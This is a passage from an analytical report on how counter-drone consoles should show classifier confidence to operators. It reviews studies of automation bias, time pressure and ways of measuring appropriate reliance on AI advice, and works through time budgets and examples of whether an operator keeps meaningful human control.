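The numbers in that experiment described the detector and stayed the same throughout, whereas a console's score changes from track to track. The score also changed from case to case in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), in which 28 American clinicians judged breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They worked first without help, then with an automated label, then with a probability for each diagnosis, and then with the suspected tumour marked as well.

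When the highest probability was below 90%, the clinicians trusted the system 0.16 points less on a five-point scale than when they had seen a label alone. They also agreed with it less and took longer. When the probability was 90% or more, their trust rose by 0.10, which could be due to chance, although the abstract says that high scores "substantially increased trust". Low scores may therefore slow people down more than high scores reassure them. The low scores probably also went to harder images, which would make a careful clinician hesitate even without a score.

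The abstract also reports that high scores led to overreliance and reduced accuracy. The evidence is a statistically significant fall in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020), while the results table lists a fall of 8.7 points for low scores as not significant (p = 0.675). These p-values would make the second estimate about 30 times as uncertain as the first, but the two estimates for trust were about equally uncertain. Swapping the p-values removes the discrepancy, so a misprint is likely. In that case, the study found lower accuracy on low-scored images and no reliable evidence of overreliance.

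The trained clinicians judged unclear images with an adviser that was right about 81% of the time, so their task was fairly similar to that of an operator judging a camera picture. However, they had no approaching aircraft to worry about, and they all went through the stages in the same order, so practice and fatigue may account for some of the differences.

Another option is to display the corrected score as a range, which can show how uncertain it is. If the base rate at the example site is between 1% and 4%, a score of 0.90 becomes "8 to 27%" instead of "15.5%". A range is harder to act on, however, and an operator who already wants to escalate may notice only the 27.

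Some classifiers produce a separate uncertainty figure, which a console could show beside the score. Golovchits and colleagues tested one that rises when the network has little evidence for any class, hoping it would flag false detections. It seemed to work across all detections, but mostly because of easy errors with low scores. Among confident detections, which an operator is most likely to act on, it ranked errors no better than the ordinary score did, so showing it would not have helped.

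### Showing reasons and evidence

A console can also show why the classifier chose its label. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested whether this helps people catch the classifier's mistakes. "Intrusion" here means a cyberattack on a drone's own network, so the 57 participants were reviewing past computer alerts, not watching for drones in the sky. All had some experience of AI, and all checked the same 20 alerts, of which the classifier had judged 14 correctly and six wrongly. One group saw only the classifier's verdicts. Another also had a dashboard of charts showing which measurements had led to each verdict, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence.

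People shown only the verdict were right 62% of the time, compared with 74% for those with the dashboard and 71% for those with the chatbot. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%, so much of the gain could have come from agreeing more often. Nguyen and colleagues also found that when participants started with the right answer and the classifier was wrong, those without explanations kept their answer in 57% of cases on average, compared with 29% in the dashboard group and 11% in the chatbot group. Each person contributed at most six alerts to these averages, but the differences between the groups are large.

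The researchers deliberately chose alerts on which the classifier's confidence did not indicate whether its label was correct, which made the task harder than it would be with a calibrated score. Even so, the result should worry anyone who plans to add a chat assistant to a console, because a fluent explanation of a wrong label can persuade an operator to accept it.

Showing raw evidence may be safer, because the operator can check the label against it. Doroftei and colleagues recommend putting the latest camera frame, a short strip of the track's history and any radio or identity signals beside each high-priority alert. Operators then don't have to search through tabs and reconcile contradictory impressions. If the frame shows flapping wings, the operator can reject the label "drone" without knowing how the classifier works. The evidence can still mislead when the console selects it, for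 example by choosing the blurred frame in which a gull looks most like a quadcopter.

### Numbers, words, badges, bars and colours

A percentage is compact and lets the operator compare tracks, provided everyone agrees on what it refers to. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a system in which three detectors each output a label and a confidence in that label, but the formula that combined them treated each confidence as the probability that a drone was present. Given only background noise, all three detectors output "no drone", and the formula produced a threat score of 0.68. The developers found and fixed the fault. An operator in a hurry could similarly read a large "0.95" next to a small "bird" as a 95% chance of a drone.

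Counts may be easier to reason with than percentages. Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which people drew more accurate conclusions from counts such as "28 in 100", but they tested only percentages in their own study.

Words such as "possible" and "likely" are quick to read and do not suggest more precision than the classifier has. But two operators on the same shift may attach quite different odds to "likely". The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), an experiment with military cadets and members of the public, it referred to how much testing and training an aid had undergone rather than to a score.

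A confidence badge is a small mark on a track's symbol that shows one of a few levels, for example with one, two or three dots. Doroftei and colleagues found that operators interpreted simple confidence badges more easily than numbers hidden in a menu or panel. The badges and numbers differed in visibility as well as format, so the comparison does not show that a badge is better than a visible number.

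Badges also need cut-off points, and these are somewhat arbitrary. In the Glasgow experiment, the label turned green above 0.66, while the clinical researchers counted any score below 0.90 as low when they analysed their results. A score of 0.80 would be green by the first rule and low by the second. With the Glasgow cut-off, a track's label changes colour when its score rises from 0.65 to 0.67 but stays green when it rises from 0.67 to 0.99.

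Small bars can show how much each sensor contributes to a combined label, so the operator can see, for instance, that a "drone" label depends entirely on radar. But if a camera and an infrared sensor both misclassify the same gull as a drone, their two bars will look like independent confirmation. To avoid this, a designer could draw sensors that tend to fail together as one group. The display should also distinguish a sensor that scanned and detected nothing from one that did not scan, since both would otherwise have an empty bar.

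Colour gets attention faster than any of these, and consoles already use it for other purposes. In the Glasgow experiment, red meant that the classifier was unsure of its label and yellow that it was moderately confident. On FAAD C2, yellow marks an unknown track, and in the changes the West Point team worked on, red marks an urgent alert. An operator who moved between such schemes could mistake a doubtful label for an emergency. It would be safer to keep colour for identification and urgency, and to show confidence in another way, such as with a solid or dashed outline.

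### The West Point changes to FAAD C2

Of these researchers, only Oo and colleagues scored changes to a real air-defence console. They interviewed operators, trainers and developers, then used the interviews to build a model of what the screen should achieve, with 16 measures such as the time to a decision to fire, the amount of clicking and operators' satisfaction. They weighted each measure by importance and converted the results to a common scale to give the whole interface a single score out of 100.

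They then wrote ten requests from the operator's point of view. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, was already working on four, and the team pursued the other six. Three had the most effect on the operator's work:

- Urgent alerts changed from orange to red, to attract attention sooner.
- The hook bubble, the box with a track's details, now opens by itself for a new track marked suspect or hostile, and can show how serious the threat may be.
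- A new menu lists the ammunition left for each weapon, so that operators do not have to remember it.

The team tested the changes on a simulator, in scenarios that included a mixed air attack on a base. The existing interface scored 56.53 out of 100, and a version with all the changes scored 69.19. Because the changes were tested together, the scores do not show how much the red alerts or the automatic bubble contributed. The paper does not report the number of participants or a statistical test of the difference.

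The score also depends on what the team chose to measure. A faster decision to fire would presumably raise it even if the decision was wrong, and the team does not list fewer wrong identifications among the improvements. The new version could therefore be easier to use and still leave operators as likely as before to follow a false label. The figures come only from the simulator. Oo and colleagues write that two of the changes were being tested at Yuma, an Army proving ground in Arizona, but that nobody had tested the changes in a live field environment.

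### On the map or in a side panel

Operators watch the map, so information shown there is most likely to influence them. Doroftei and colleagues found that uncertainty worked best when it was explicit on the main view, for example as an ellipse around a track showing where the object might be. A thin mark for a precise radar track and a wide ellipse for a rough passive-radar one would keep an operator from sending a camera to search too small a patch of sky. But forty tracks with ellipses, badges and bars would hide much of the map. They therefore suggest three layers: the map and alerts always in view, sensor panels and timelines on request, and logs and settings further away.

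Small cards that expand when the pointer rests on them worked better for showing the details of a single track than large pop-up windows, which cover neighbouring tracks. FAAD C2's automatic hook bubble saves the operator a click, but it may also hide a second drone beside the first.

Bubbles that open automatically also direct the operator's attention according to a rule. The West Point team first proposed opening one for any aircraft heading for the base above a certain speed, a rule that a slow quadcopter might not trigger. The version that Northrop Grumman built opens one for new suspect and hostile tracks. If the software leaves a hostile drone marked "unknown", no bubble opens, and an operator who relies on the bubbles may make an omission error.

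A more basic problem with many consoles is that each sensor has its own screen. In Small Wars Journal's *C-UAS Operations* (2026), Bill Edwards, who directs counter-drone operations and training at the contractor ENSCO, describes an operator moving between windows for six or more data streams. Radio detections, radar tracks and camera pictures may each have different symbols, update rates and ways of expressing confidence. The operator then has to match them mentally, including their times and position errors. Edwards argues that a more accurate classifier is of limited value if its output arrives on another screen. His article is an opinion based on his experience in the industry, and it gives no measurements.

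If the software wrongly joins a radar track of a gull to the radio signal of a drone half a mile away, the combined picture on a single screen looks more convincing than two separate screens would. An operator needs a quick way to see which detections went into a track, and the sensor panels in the second layer are a reasonable place to show them.

Some information that is not about any one track is worth keeping next to the map. Doroftei and colleagues recommend small displays of wind, visibility and radio congestion. If confidence falls on every camera label as fog comes in, the operator can then see the likely cause without searching through diagnostic pages.

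### When the display changes

The icing experiment suggests that confidence should change as evidence arrives. Slides from the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, call the pilots' display a "confidence trend display", which showed both the current level and its recent history. The history is useful on a console too, because a score of 0.70 that has climbed steadily from 0.40 while a drone approached the camera should be read differently from one that has just fallen from 0.95.

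The screen must also show how old each score is. If a drone passes behind a hangar, the map may still display its last position and a score of 0.92. A symbol that fades with time since the last detection would warn the operator that both are out of date. Doroftei and colleagues recommend such marks, as well as a narrow timeline for each track that records detections, losses and recoveries, so that an operator who has been on the phone can see what they missed. A faded symbol could mislead if it makes the drone seem less dangerous, because a drone that has just disappeared near the fence may need more attention than one in plain view.

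Labels that change too readily cause a different problem. If a track's drone score moves between 0.49 and 0.51 every second, a display that always shows the top class would keep switching between "bird" and "drone", and the operator would either be distracted or learn to ignore it. When many tracks appear at once, Doroftei and colleagues advise holding labels steady for the top threats and clustering the less important tracks. But a steady label can hide a real change in the evidence, such as a camera finding that the top threat is a police drone. One way to avoid this is to ignore small movements in the score but change the label at once when a new sensor contradicts it.

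When the software changes a label, a short reason helps. "Bird to drone: radio control link detected" gives the operator something to check, while a silent switch looks like a fault. Doroftei and colleagues report that operators in the European trials who saw such reasons adjusted their trust more accurately and second-guessed the system less. Less second-guessing helps only when the system is right. In the cyberattack experiment, explanations also reduced second-guessing, and people gave up many correct answers as a result.

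Doroftei and colleagues recommend that each alert show both severity and confidence, and that the console group alerts that arrive close together and limit repeats from the same track. Alerts that are low on either measure would stay unobtrusive, and those that are high on both would stand out. Applied literally, this rule would produce only an unobtrusive alert for a track that has a 15% chance of being a drone but is heading straight for a fuel depot. It is safer to show severity and confidence separately and to base the alert's prominence on the possible damage.

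The NDIA slides also summarise an experiment by Okamura and Yamada (2020) that led to a guideline to prompt people only when their trust clearly needs correcting. This would reduce clutter. However, a console can detect misplaced trust only if it has information on which of the operator's decisions were wrong, and it seldom has that information.

### One track drawn three ways

The track from the first example is a small object a mile from the fence and 80 seconds away. The radar classifier gives it a "drone" score of 0.90, which at the example site means about a 15.5% chance of a drone and a 4% chance of a hostile one. There is no camera image of it yet, the radio receiver is down for repair, and the last radar detection was four seconds ago.

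| What the screen shows | What the operator would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| A red drone symbol on the map, with no number | "This is a drone, and it is dangerous. I should report an attack." |
| The words "Drone 90%" beside the track | "This is almost certainly a drone. I should report it and ask whether to jam it." |
| "Possible drone: about 15 in 100 tracks like this are drones. Radar only, no camera view yet, radio receiver down, last seen 4 seconds ago" | "This is probably a bird, but only the radar has seen it. I should turn the camera onto it." |

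The first screen leaves out the uncertainty and suggests hostility without evidence. The second shows a number that was correct on the maker's test set but is wrong here. Operators who reported every such track as a drone would be wrong about 85% of the time.

The third screen leads to the most sensible next step, but it has weaknesses. It takes longer to read, so a designer might put only "possible, radar only" on the map and the rest on a card that opens when the operator hovers over the track. An operator who has turned the camera onto twenty gulls in a row may stop checking, even though about 15 of every 100 such tracks are drones and about four are hostile. The figure also goes out of date when the base rate changes, and an operator who still sees "15 in 100" during an attack would be more likely to ignore real drones. The card should therefore show the time of the last base-rate update.

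## Fitting the decision into the time available

The third screen in that example takes the longest to read. Whether an operator has time to read it depends on how far away the sensors detect the object, how fast it flies, and how long the rest of the response takes.

### A worked time budget

The figures below are illustrative, and a site would replace them with its own measurements. Assume that:

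- the radar detects a drone 2 km away, flying straight towards the site;
- the defenders must stop it before it comes within 500 m;
- the software needs 5 seconds to produce a first label;
- the camera needs 10 seconds to turn, focus and give a usable picture;
- the engagement takes 20 seconds, from the order to the moment the drone stops.

The label, the camera check and the engagement take 35 seconds however fast the drone flies. The operator can use whatever is left for judgment:

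$$t_{\text{judge}} = \frac{d_{\text{detect}} - d_{\text{stop}}}{v} - t_{\text{fixed}}$$

Here $d_{\text{detect}}$ and $d_{\text{stop}}$ are the two distances, $v$ is the drone's speed and $t_{\text{fixed}}$ is the 35 seconds.

| Speed | Time to fly from 2 km to 500 m | Time left for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 150 s | 115 s |
| 20 m/s | 75 s | 40 s |
| 30 m/s | 50 s | 15 s |
| 40 m/s | 37.5 s | 2.5 s |
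| 50 m/s | 30 s | none (5 s short) |

The object in the earlier example flew at about 20 m/s. Doubling that speed halves the total time but cuts the time for judgment to a sixteenth, because the other steps take as long as before. Above about 43 m/s, even an operator who decided instantly would be too late.

The operator may not know which row applies. A drone that flies the first half of the distance at 20 m/s and the second half at 40 m/s leaves 21 seconds, not the 40 seconds it would leave at a constant 20 m/s. Doroftei and colleagues recommend drawing a cone on the map that shows where a track is likely to go, with bands for arrival time, so that operators can anticipate the drone's movements. The cone still depends on the drone's current speed and course.

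The budget also leaves out some common delays. The trials that Doroftei and colleagues reviewed point to slow sensor updates, poor links between different makers' equipment, and rules that require an airport operator to consult someone else before anyone jams a drone. If that consultation takes 30 seconds, the operator has 10 seconds left at 20 m/s and none at 40 m/s. Doroftei and colleagues propose that evaluators time how long operators take to acknowledge an alert, start tracking and verify a target. Those measurements could replace the invented figures here.

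### What a second drone takes away

Suppose two drones appear together at 2 km, both flying at 20 m/s. The software can label both at once, but the site has one camera, a weapon that engages one drone at a time, and one operator, who has to attend to every step. Labeling takes 5 seconds, the two camera checks take 20 in total and the two engagements take 40. That leaves 10 of the 75 seconds, or 5 seconds to judge each drone, compared with 40 seconds for a single drone. A jammer that stopped both drones at once would raise this to 15 seconds each.

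At 40 m/s the drones arrive in 37.5 seconds, so the operator cannot complete the sequence, which takes 45 seconds even with the jammer. Skipping both camera checks leaves 12.5 seconds to judge the two drones from their labels alone, and skipping only one leaves 2.5 seconds for both judgments. The camera check is the easiest step to drop, but it may also be the operator's only independent evidence about what the classifier has labelled.

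Doroftei and colleagues say that test methods for counter-drone systems call for tens of tracks at once, and they suggest a "focus mode" that temporarily shows only the most important track. This helps an operator finish one decision, but it can hide the drone that needs the next decision.

### What people leave out when they hurry

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, list the usual ways people cope with a deadline. They work faster, give less weight to information that seems minor, and ignore some of it. They also tend to stick to one way of solving a problem, even a poor one. At a console, an operator in a hurry might read the label and miss the note that the radio receiver is down. Another might decide early that a track is an attacker and then interpret every turn as an evasive manoeuvre, much as stress may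 have led the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes to misread an airliner in 1988.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for a gun or knife in X-ray pictures of bags. Participants moved a small window over each picture with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it they uncovered. Those who had ten seconds per bag were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those who had five. The five-second group searched faster but still uncovered less of the bag before deciding that it held no weapon.

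Most of the extra errors were missed weapons. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points on bags with a weapon and by 4.0 points on bags without one. Part of the difference may be due to the test counting a bag as safe if the participant had not answered when the time ran out. Similarly, when a console is in semi-automatic mode, the drone gets through if the operator does not answer.

The shorter limit also made people depend more on their expectations. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the picture. People given ten seconds found weapons equally well wherever the weapons appeared, but with five seconds they did 4.8 points better in the usual quarter than elsewhere. Operators who expect drones from the east may likewise be slower to find one that comes from the west.

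### More dependence on the automated cue

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested whether people rely more on automated advice when they are short of time. In their main experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for an imaginary alien based on its symptoms and a set of rules. Most received advice from an AI system, which recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw one timer for the whole session and another that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle.

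In the table, accuracy counts a second-best medicine as half right. The last two columns show how often people gave the AI's answer when its advice was wrong or second-best.

| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Followed poor advice, no timer | Followed poor advice, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
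| AI advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then AI advice | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

The AI helped people keep most of their accuracy under time pressure, but those who saw its advice first also followed more of its mistakes. People who had to answer before seeing the advice followed fewer mistakes but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. A console could impose the same order by hiding the label until the operator has recorded what the camera shows. An operator who has 40 seconds, as at 20 m/s, could spare the extra 14, but one who has 2.5 seconds could not. The puzzles were unfamiliar and nobody's safety depended on them, so the exact effects will differ at a console.

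The timer changed behaviour even though people could continue past the 60 seconds, when it only turned red and counted into negative numbers. A countdown on a console would show operators how long they have, but it might also make them quicker to accept a false label.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between working with and without the timer. Their reliance on poor advice rose only from 51% to 56% under the timer, which could be due to chance. But people who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it disappeared. If operators behave the same way, crews who train only on fast attacks may keep skipping checks when they have plenty of time.

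Time pressure can increase reliance on AI advice even among experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Participants with more years of experience relied on the advice less.

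Wrong advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) with the countdown, and in the same number without it. However, the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases on each side, Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right, so the risk from any one piece of wrong advice was higher than 7%.

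### When more dependence helps

Depending more on an aid helps if the aid is better at the task than the person. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, varied time pressure and the aid's reliability in a simulated search for targets from a drone. People under time pressure depended more on the aid. Their results improved when it was highly reliable and got worse when it was not.

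*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which people who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people under time pressure followed it and did at least as well as the aid. In Tunstall and Rice's own experiment, the benefit of time pressure was smaller when the targets were easy to find. Rice and colleagues suggest time pressure as a possible cure for people's failure to use reliable automation.

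Hurrying operators into following a classifier's "drone" labels would be risky at a console where drones are rare. Most of these labels are wrong at the example site, so operators would mostly make commission errors. During an attack in which half the tracks were drones, 95% of the same classifier's "drone" labels would be right, and following them quickly would usually be the better policy.

Time pressure does not always increase dependence. In half the trials of the luggage experiment, people had an aid that was right on 85% of bags. Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that people with five seconds depended on it more than people with ten. They point out that the experiments by Rice's group imposed much stronger time pressure, and that people in their own experiment were slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

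M. L. Cummings, then at MIT's Humans and Automation Laboratory, worked with Boussemart and others on a more military task. Sixteen people, mostly students, had five minutes to match missiles to missions, by hand or with a program that suggested a plan. In one scenario, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving participants 90 seconds to start again. The odds of using the program were about twice as high in that scenario (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). Overall performance did not change significantly.

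The study measured how often people used the aid, not automation bias. The program's plans were seldom the best possible but always obeyed the fixed rules, so using it was rarely a serious mistake. Several participants told Boussemart and colleagues afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best result in the hurried scenario came from someone who accepted the program's plan and then corrected one pair of missiles. A counter-drone operator with a wrong label cannot make such a small correction, because the whole decision to engage depends on the label.

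### Ways of gaining time and what they cost

**Detecting the drone earlier.** To give the operator 40 seconds against a drone at 40 m/s, the site would have to detect it at 3.5 km. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so detecting the same drone at 3.5 km instead of 2 km takes about nine times the radar sensitivity or power. Hills and buildings may still hide a low-flying drone. The radar would also cover three times the area, so if birds are spread evenly, there would be three times as many to sort out, which would take up some of the extra time.

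**Deciding in advance.** The site can register its own drones' flight plans and mark zones where no friendly drone may fly. Any drone in such a zone is then unauthorised, so the operator doesn't need to establish whose it is. Doroftei and colleagues also recommend writing messages in advance, so that an operator alerting the police only has to fill in the details. However, a mistake in a prepared rule affects every track it covers until somebody corrects it. A police drone launched in an emergency would count as an intruder, and so would a friendly drone flying an hour late. An attacker who learned an approved route could fly along it.

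While the operator is still deciding, the console can take reversible steps such as turning the camera, aiming the weapon without firing, or warning people to go indoors. If aiming takes 10 of the 20 seconds needed for an engagement and the console does it during the camera check, the operator has 12.5 seconds to decide about a drone flying at 40 m/s, instead of 2.5. But sending staff indoors for every "drone" label at the example site would interrupt them 68 times a day, mostly for false alarms, and they would soon stop going. Aiming early may also make it harder for the operator to reconsider the first label. Jamming is only partly reversible, because the drone may land, fly home or fall.

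The system could fire unless the operator stops it, as Patriot does in automatic mode. Against a drone flying at 40 m/s, it would fire 17.5 seconds after detection. The operator would still have only 2.5 seconds to judge, but hesitating would no longer let the drone through. It could, however, let the system fire on a wrong label. Because false labels are so common on an ordinary day, this mode is better confined to attacks or closed airspace. Someone then has to notice that the attack is over and switch the mode off before friendly aircraft return.

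### Whether 2.5 seconds amounts to control

In semi-automatic mode, a human controls every engagement in the sense that nothing fires until the operator presses a key. This makes the system safer only if the operator would refuse when the label is wrong, and refusing takes time as well as authority.

In the luggage experiment, participants who had five seconds per bag took about 2.5 seconds on average to identify a weapon correctly and about 4 seconds to decide correctly that there was none. They could stop as soon as they found a weapon, but ruling one out meant searching more of the bag. An operator with very little time may likewise be able to confirm a threat but not rule one out. A single drone against the sky is easier to examine than a packed bag, but the operator also has to consider who owns the drone and what it is doing, and a picture may not show either.

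A site could test its claim of human control by inserting false labels into exercises run at realistic speeds. If operators approved 98% of the correct labels and 96% of the false ones, requiring their approval would prevent very few mistakes. If they refused most of the false labels, they would be exercising some control, even with only 2.5 seconds to decide.

The best defence of the site's statement is that people exercised control much earlier. A commander who closes the airspace at noon and orders crews to engage anything that enters it after dark has hours to consider the risks, and the operator who presses the key that night is carrying out that decision. A trained operator can also answer one simple question very quickly, such as whether a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire, if the console shows the answer in a fixed place. On this view, the 2.5 seconds are only a last chance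 to stop something people have already thought through.

A rule written in advance is a good answer to the charge that no human is in control, but it shifts control from the operator to whoever wrote it, and it works only while the commander's assumptions hold. An airliner might divert into the closed airspace, or a rescue helicopter might take off without warning. Someone with the authority to suspend the rule has to watch for such changes, because the operator may not have time to recognise one, and without that monitoring the operator's consent is a formality.

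A site with so little time should therefore specify exactly what the operator can veto, and test that veto at full speed. It should also record who approved the rule and when it expires, so that an inquiry into a wrongful engagement examines that approval as well as what the operator did in the last 2.5 seconds.

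## Measuring how often people follow wrong cues and reject right ones

When evaluators test an operator's veto with false labels, the same decisions can make a crew look careful or careless, depending on which ones the evaluators count and what total they divide by.

Researchers have not agreed on a method. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI systems. Ten mainly measured whether people ended up accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Ten others checked whether the advice changed people's minds, and two also asked whether its influence did good or harm. In this literature, "reliance" in the name of a measure means following advice in general, not the narrower sense of holding back when the system gives no cue.

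### One exercise, counted several ways

Suppose an operator works through 100 recorded tracks. For each one, the operator looks at the camera picture, records "drone" or "not a drone", sees the console's label, and then gives a final answer. The evaluator knows what every object was.

| First answer | Console's label | Tracks | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
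| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The operator's first answers were right on 72 tracks, the console's labels on 80 and the final answers on 81. An evaluator can describe how the operator used the labels in at least six ways:

| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the label, out of all tracks | 83 of 100 (0.83) |
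| Commission rate | Wrong labels followed, out of all wrong labels | 11 of 20 (0.55) |
| Rejection rate for right labels | Right labels rejected, out of all right labels | 8 of 80 (0.10) |
| Switch fraction | Changes to match the label, out of all first answers that differed from it | 15 of 32 (0.47) |
| Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) | Changes from a wrong answer to a right label, out of all chances to make one | 12 of 20 (0.60) |
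| Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept against a wrong label, out of all chances to keep one | 9 of 12 (0.75) |

The agreement fraction of 0.83 overstates how much the operator depended on the console, because on 68 of the 83 tracks where they agreed, the operator had already given the same answer before seeing the label. The switch fraction leaves out these 68 tracks, but it doesn't distinguish the 12 changes for the better from the three for the worse.

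The commission rate matters most to a police officer whose drone the operator has jammed, but it does not show that the console caused the error. In eight of the 11 cases, the operator had made the same mistake before seeing the label. A wrong label changed a right answer to a wrong one in only three cases.

RAIR and RSR isolate the console's influence. Schemmer and colleagues proposed them in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formal definitions:

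$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected by right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

An evaluator needs both RAIR and RSR, because an operator who always adopts the label scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and one who never changes an answer scores the reverse. In the cyberattack experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the groups using a dashboard of explanations and a chatbot had the same switch fraction, 0.57, and nearly the same RAIR, 0.50 and 0.48. The chatbot's danger appeared only in the RSR, which was less than half the dashboard group's.

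Neither measure covers the eight tracks on which the operator and the console made the same mistake. On a real console these could be the worst cases, because the agreement looks like confirmation. An evaluator should therefore report the commission rate as well as the RSR.

The omission rate is the share of drones the operator misses when the console raises no alert, so it must be measured on separate tracks. Suppose the exercise also includes ten drones that are visible in the raw picture but trigger no alert. If the operator misses six, the omission rate is 60%. The evaluator needs a comparison without the console to find out how many of those misses are due to it. If the same operator misses three of ten similar drones when no console is running, depending on alerts probably accounts for three of the six misses.

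The measurement method can also change the result. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed made people answer before seeing the advice, since RAIR and RSR require it. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who answered first followed less of the poor advice than those who saw the advice immediately. An exercise that asks crews to answer before seeing the label may therefore make them look more independent than they are on a console that shows it immediately.

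### When a few trials decide the score

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) applied these measures to 249 people who answered logic questions with the help of an AI adviser. In each batch of six questions, the adviser was right on four and misleading on two. After the first batch, people estimated how many they had answered correctly. Those who overestimated averaged 0.27 on both RAIR and RSR. Those who judged themselves accurately averaged 0.58 on RAIR and 0.41 on RSR, and those who underestimated averaged 0.65 and 0.67.

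The paper concludes that people who overrate themselves make poor use of advice. That may be true, but part of the pattern comes from how the researchers grouped participants. They subtracted each person's real score from their estimated score on the same six questions, so anyone who happened to do badly was more likely to be classed as overconfident. Some participants then took a tutorial that showed them their mistakes and answered another batch of questions. RSR rose from 0.29 to 0.52 among those who had overestimated themselves and fell from 0.72 to 0.30 among those who had underestimated themselves. The researchers attribute both changes to the tutorial, but RSR would also move this way if much of the initial difference between the groups was due to luck.

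Each person's RSR in a batch was based on at most two decisions, so one lucky guess could move it from 0 to 1. If a supervisor ranked operators by RSR after a short exercise, the ranking would mostly reflect luck.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory offers another pair of measures. Sensitivity is how well the operator tells right labels from wrong ones, and bias is how readily the operator accepts labels, right or wrong. This bias differs from automation bias and is not necessarily a fault.

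The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of right labels that the operator accepts, here 72 of 80, or 0.90. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrong labels that the operator accepts, here 11 of 20, or 0.55. These rates describe the operator's judgment of the labels, not the classifier's judgment of the tracks. The function $z$ converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.9)$ is about 1.28:

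$$d' = z(H) - z(F) = 1.282 - 0.126 = 1.156$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)] = -0.704$$

Sensitivity, written $d'$, is zero for an operator who accepts right and wrong labels equally often. The bias $c$ is zero for an operator who leans neither way and negative for one who leans towards accepting. If crews approved 98% of correct labels and 96% of false ones, their sensitivity would be only 0.30. The formulas assume that the strength of the operator's evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong labels. They cannot be used if a rate is exactly 0 or 1, so small exercises need an adjustment.

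Whether a leaning helps depends on how often the labels are right. An operator with the same sensitivity and no leaning would accept about 72% of right labels and 28% of wrong ones, and would get 72 answers right in the exercise instead of 81. But at the example site on an ordinary day, only 19 of the 68 "drone" labels are right. The operator who leans towards accepting would judge about 39 of the 68 correctly, and the one without a leaning about 49. These figures treat both kinds of mistake as equally serious, which they would not be at a site guarding a fuel depot.

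*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended the better vehicle 75% of the time, and some students also saw whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, these students took longer, accepted fewer right recommendations and rejected more wrong ones. The confidence information did not improve accuracy overall, but showing students how the program had reached its recommendation did make their use of it more accurate.

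The pilots in the icing experiment may have done something similar. According to the same paper, many said they disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, even when it was right.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

For *What is Human in Judgment*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians. The civilians, who took the test in 2022, came from nine countries, had all attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets took the test in May 2025.

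Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones. In the real rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft, and some features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds the person then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing" it.

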